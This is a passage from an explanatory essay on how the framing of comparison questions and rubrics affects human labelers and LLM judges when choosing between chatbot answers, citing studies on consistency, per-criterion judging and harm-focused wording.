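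Having judges explain their reasoning before comparing didn't help much either. On the misleading pairs, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 5 points and GPT-4o's by 3, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Accuracy improved when the judge wrote about each answer in a separate session and then compared the answers with both sets of notes in view. The gain was 18 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.3 for GPT-4o. In one pair, the user had asked for an example of artificial intelligence. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the answers directly, it preferred a long list of applications to a description of one robot vacuum cleaner. When it assessed the list alone, it noticed that the user had wanted a single example.

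The method takes two extra calls per pair, though a developer can reuse the notes when the same answer appears again. It is unknown whether the method would also reduce the difference between selecting and rejecting. That difference disappeared when Chen's students talked through their reasons, but giving reasons may not have been the cause.

A more direct way to address the weighting is to ask about each criterion separately. A labeler might say which answer is more accurate, which is clearer and which is safer, and the developer then combines the verdicts by a fixed formula. The question's wording can't change the weights in the formula, although it could still affect the verdict on each criterion. This is an inference from how compatibility works, and the method moves the difficulty to choosing the criteria and weights.

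AI judges should assess each criterion in a separate call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging each criterion alone with judging them all together. For medical conversations, Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of criteria, but because each conversation had many criteria, every verdict matched in only 36% of conversations. Repeating the same request produced at least 98% agreement, so random variation wasn't the main cause of the differences. Separate calls avoid the problem, but these conversations would have needed an average of 11.5 calls each.

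More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judging criteria separately rather than together clearly changed accuracy in only four combinations of judge and dataset.

Fixed rubrics can also make judges more consistent. Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. Contradictions caused by reversing the order of the answers fell by 16.1%, and inconsistencies in the overall ranking fell by 11.0%. They conclude that without a fixed rubric, judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. A fixed rubric might also keep the criteria the same for "which is better?" and "which is worse?", but they didn't test that.

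Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer rubrics make AI judges agree more with people. They used five current judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and had a model rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, a measure of agreement between the judges (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) rose from about 0.58 to about 0.65, but the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. A developer therefore can't use agreement between judges alone to show that a new wording is better, and also needs some human labels.

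A rubric's content may matter more than how clearly it is phrased. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context brought AI judges' ratings closer to those of human raters, though this depended on the subject and the judge. Anand found that a reliable ranking required 18 judges with a generic rubric, but only 3 with a benchmark's own instructions, with a wider scale and some reference answers.

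### Should the question match the decision?

If the aim is to catch harmful answers, it seems natural to ask which answer is more harmful. Compatibility supports this wording, because a dangerous detail should count for more when the question asks about harm. The gains from Goal-Reversed Prompting are also direct, though not strong, evidence for the reject frame.

Asking "which is more harmful?" instead of "which is better?" asks for the worse answer rather than the better one, and changes the criterion from overall quality to harm. The change of criterion probably matters more, and "which is less harmful?" makes the same change without asking for the worse answer. A developer who catches more dangerous answers with a harm question should try both harm wordings before attributing the improvement to asking for the worse answer.

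The reasons for using one neutral wording are mainly practical. Developers reuse labels for purposes nobody had in mind when writing the question, as happened with Anthropic's red-teaming data. Loaded wording could also influence the verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues analyzed rubrics for AI judges and found that words about failure and negation were more common in those that led to negative verdicts, and affirmative verbs in those that led to positive ones. This is only a correlation, since people may write "must not" about mistakes that chatbots often make. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* provides more direct support, reporting that rubrics designed to reduce confirmation bias tended to improve AI judges' agreement with people.

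"Which is better?" is the select frame, so it isn't neutral. Its advantages are that people misread it less often and that most existing labels were collected with it.

It makes sense to match the criterion to the decision and keep the frame the same. A developer worried about harm should ask about harm separately and give that answer more weight. Using the reject frame to make labelers more cautious is a poor substitute because its effect is unpredictable. In experiments on people, the share selecting the enriched option plus the share rejecting it has ranged from about 80% to well over 120%, so switching to the reject frame could make labelers more lenient toward flawed answers.

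Matching the question to the decision can also make reviews less cautious when reviewers approve or block answers from a longer list. If Yaniv and Schul's findings about shortlists apply to chatbot answers, reviewers asked to remove the harmful answers would let more borderline cases through than reviewers asked to list the safe ones. Asking for the safe answers would then be more cautious, even when the decision is which answers to block.

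A comparison cannot establish that an answer is safe to release, because the less harmful of two answers may still explain how to make a weapon. To decide that, a reviewer has to judge each answer against a fixed standard, whichever comparison question the developer uses.
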